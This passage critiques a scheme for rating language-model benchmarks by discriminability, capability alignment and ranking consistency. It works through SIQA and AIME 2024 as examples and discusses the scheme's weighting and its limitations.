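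Like negative discrimination, a low capability alignment score can indicate wrong answer keys. SIQA, a test of social situations, scored only 0.23 overall and between 0.20 and 0.27 in each of the four model families, which suggests a problem with its questions. But a saturated test scores well on capability alignment. If every model scores 98 percent on the test, inversions can make up at most 2 percent of comparisons, so the alignment score is at least 0.79, and the researchers count anything above 0.6 as good. The criterion also relies on the assumption that larger models are better. If Llama 3.1 70B is in fact less safe than the 8B version, the items that reveal this would count as faulty.

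As Qian and colleagues acknowledge, ranking consistency is partly circular because it uses benchmarks to judge benchmarks. It would also penalise a test that is the first to measure something properly. AutoBencher's novelty measure instead rewards a ranking that older tests don't predict.

To combine the criteria, they rescale ranking consistency to run from 0 to 1, give it and discriminability a weight of 0.3 each, and give capability alignment 0.4. The mathematics competition AIME 2024 gets

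0.3 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.79

AIME has the highest rating of the 15 benchmarks, although its ranking of models agreed least with those of its peers, with a correlation of 0.52 before rescaling. The low agreement may be noise, because the test has only 30 problems. Perfect agreement would have added just 0.07 to the rating. A weighted average lets a wide spread make up for a doubtful ranking, so an engineer who runs these checks should report each result separately.
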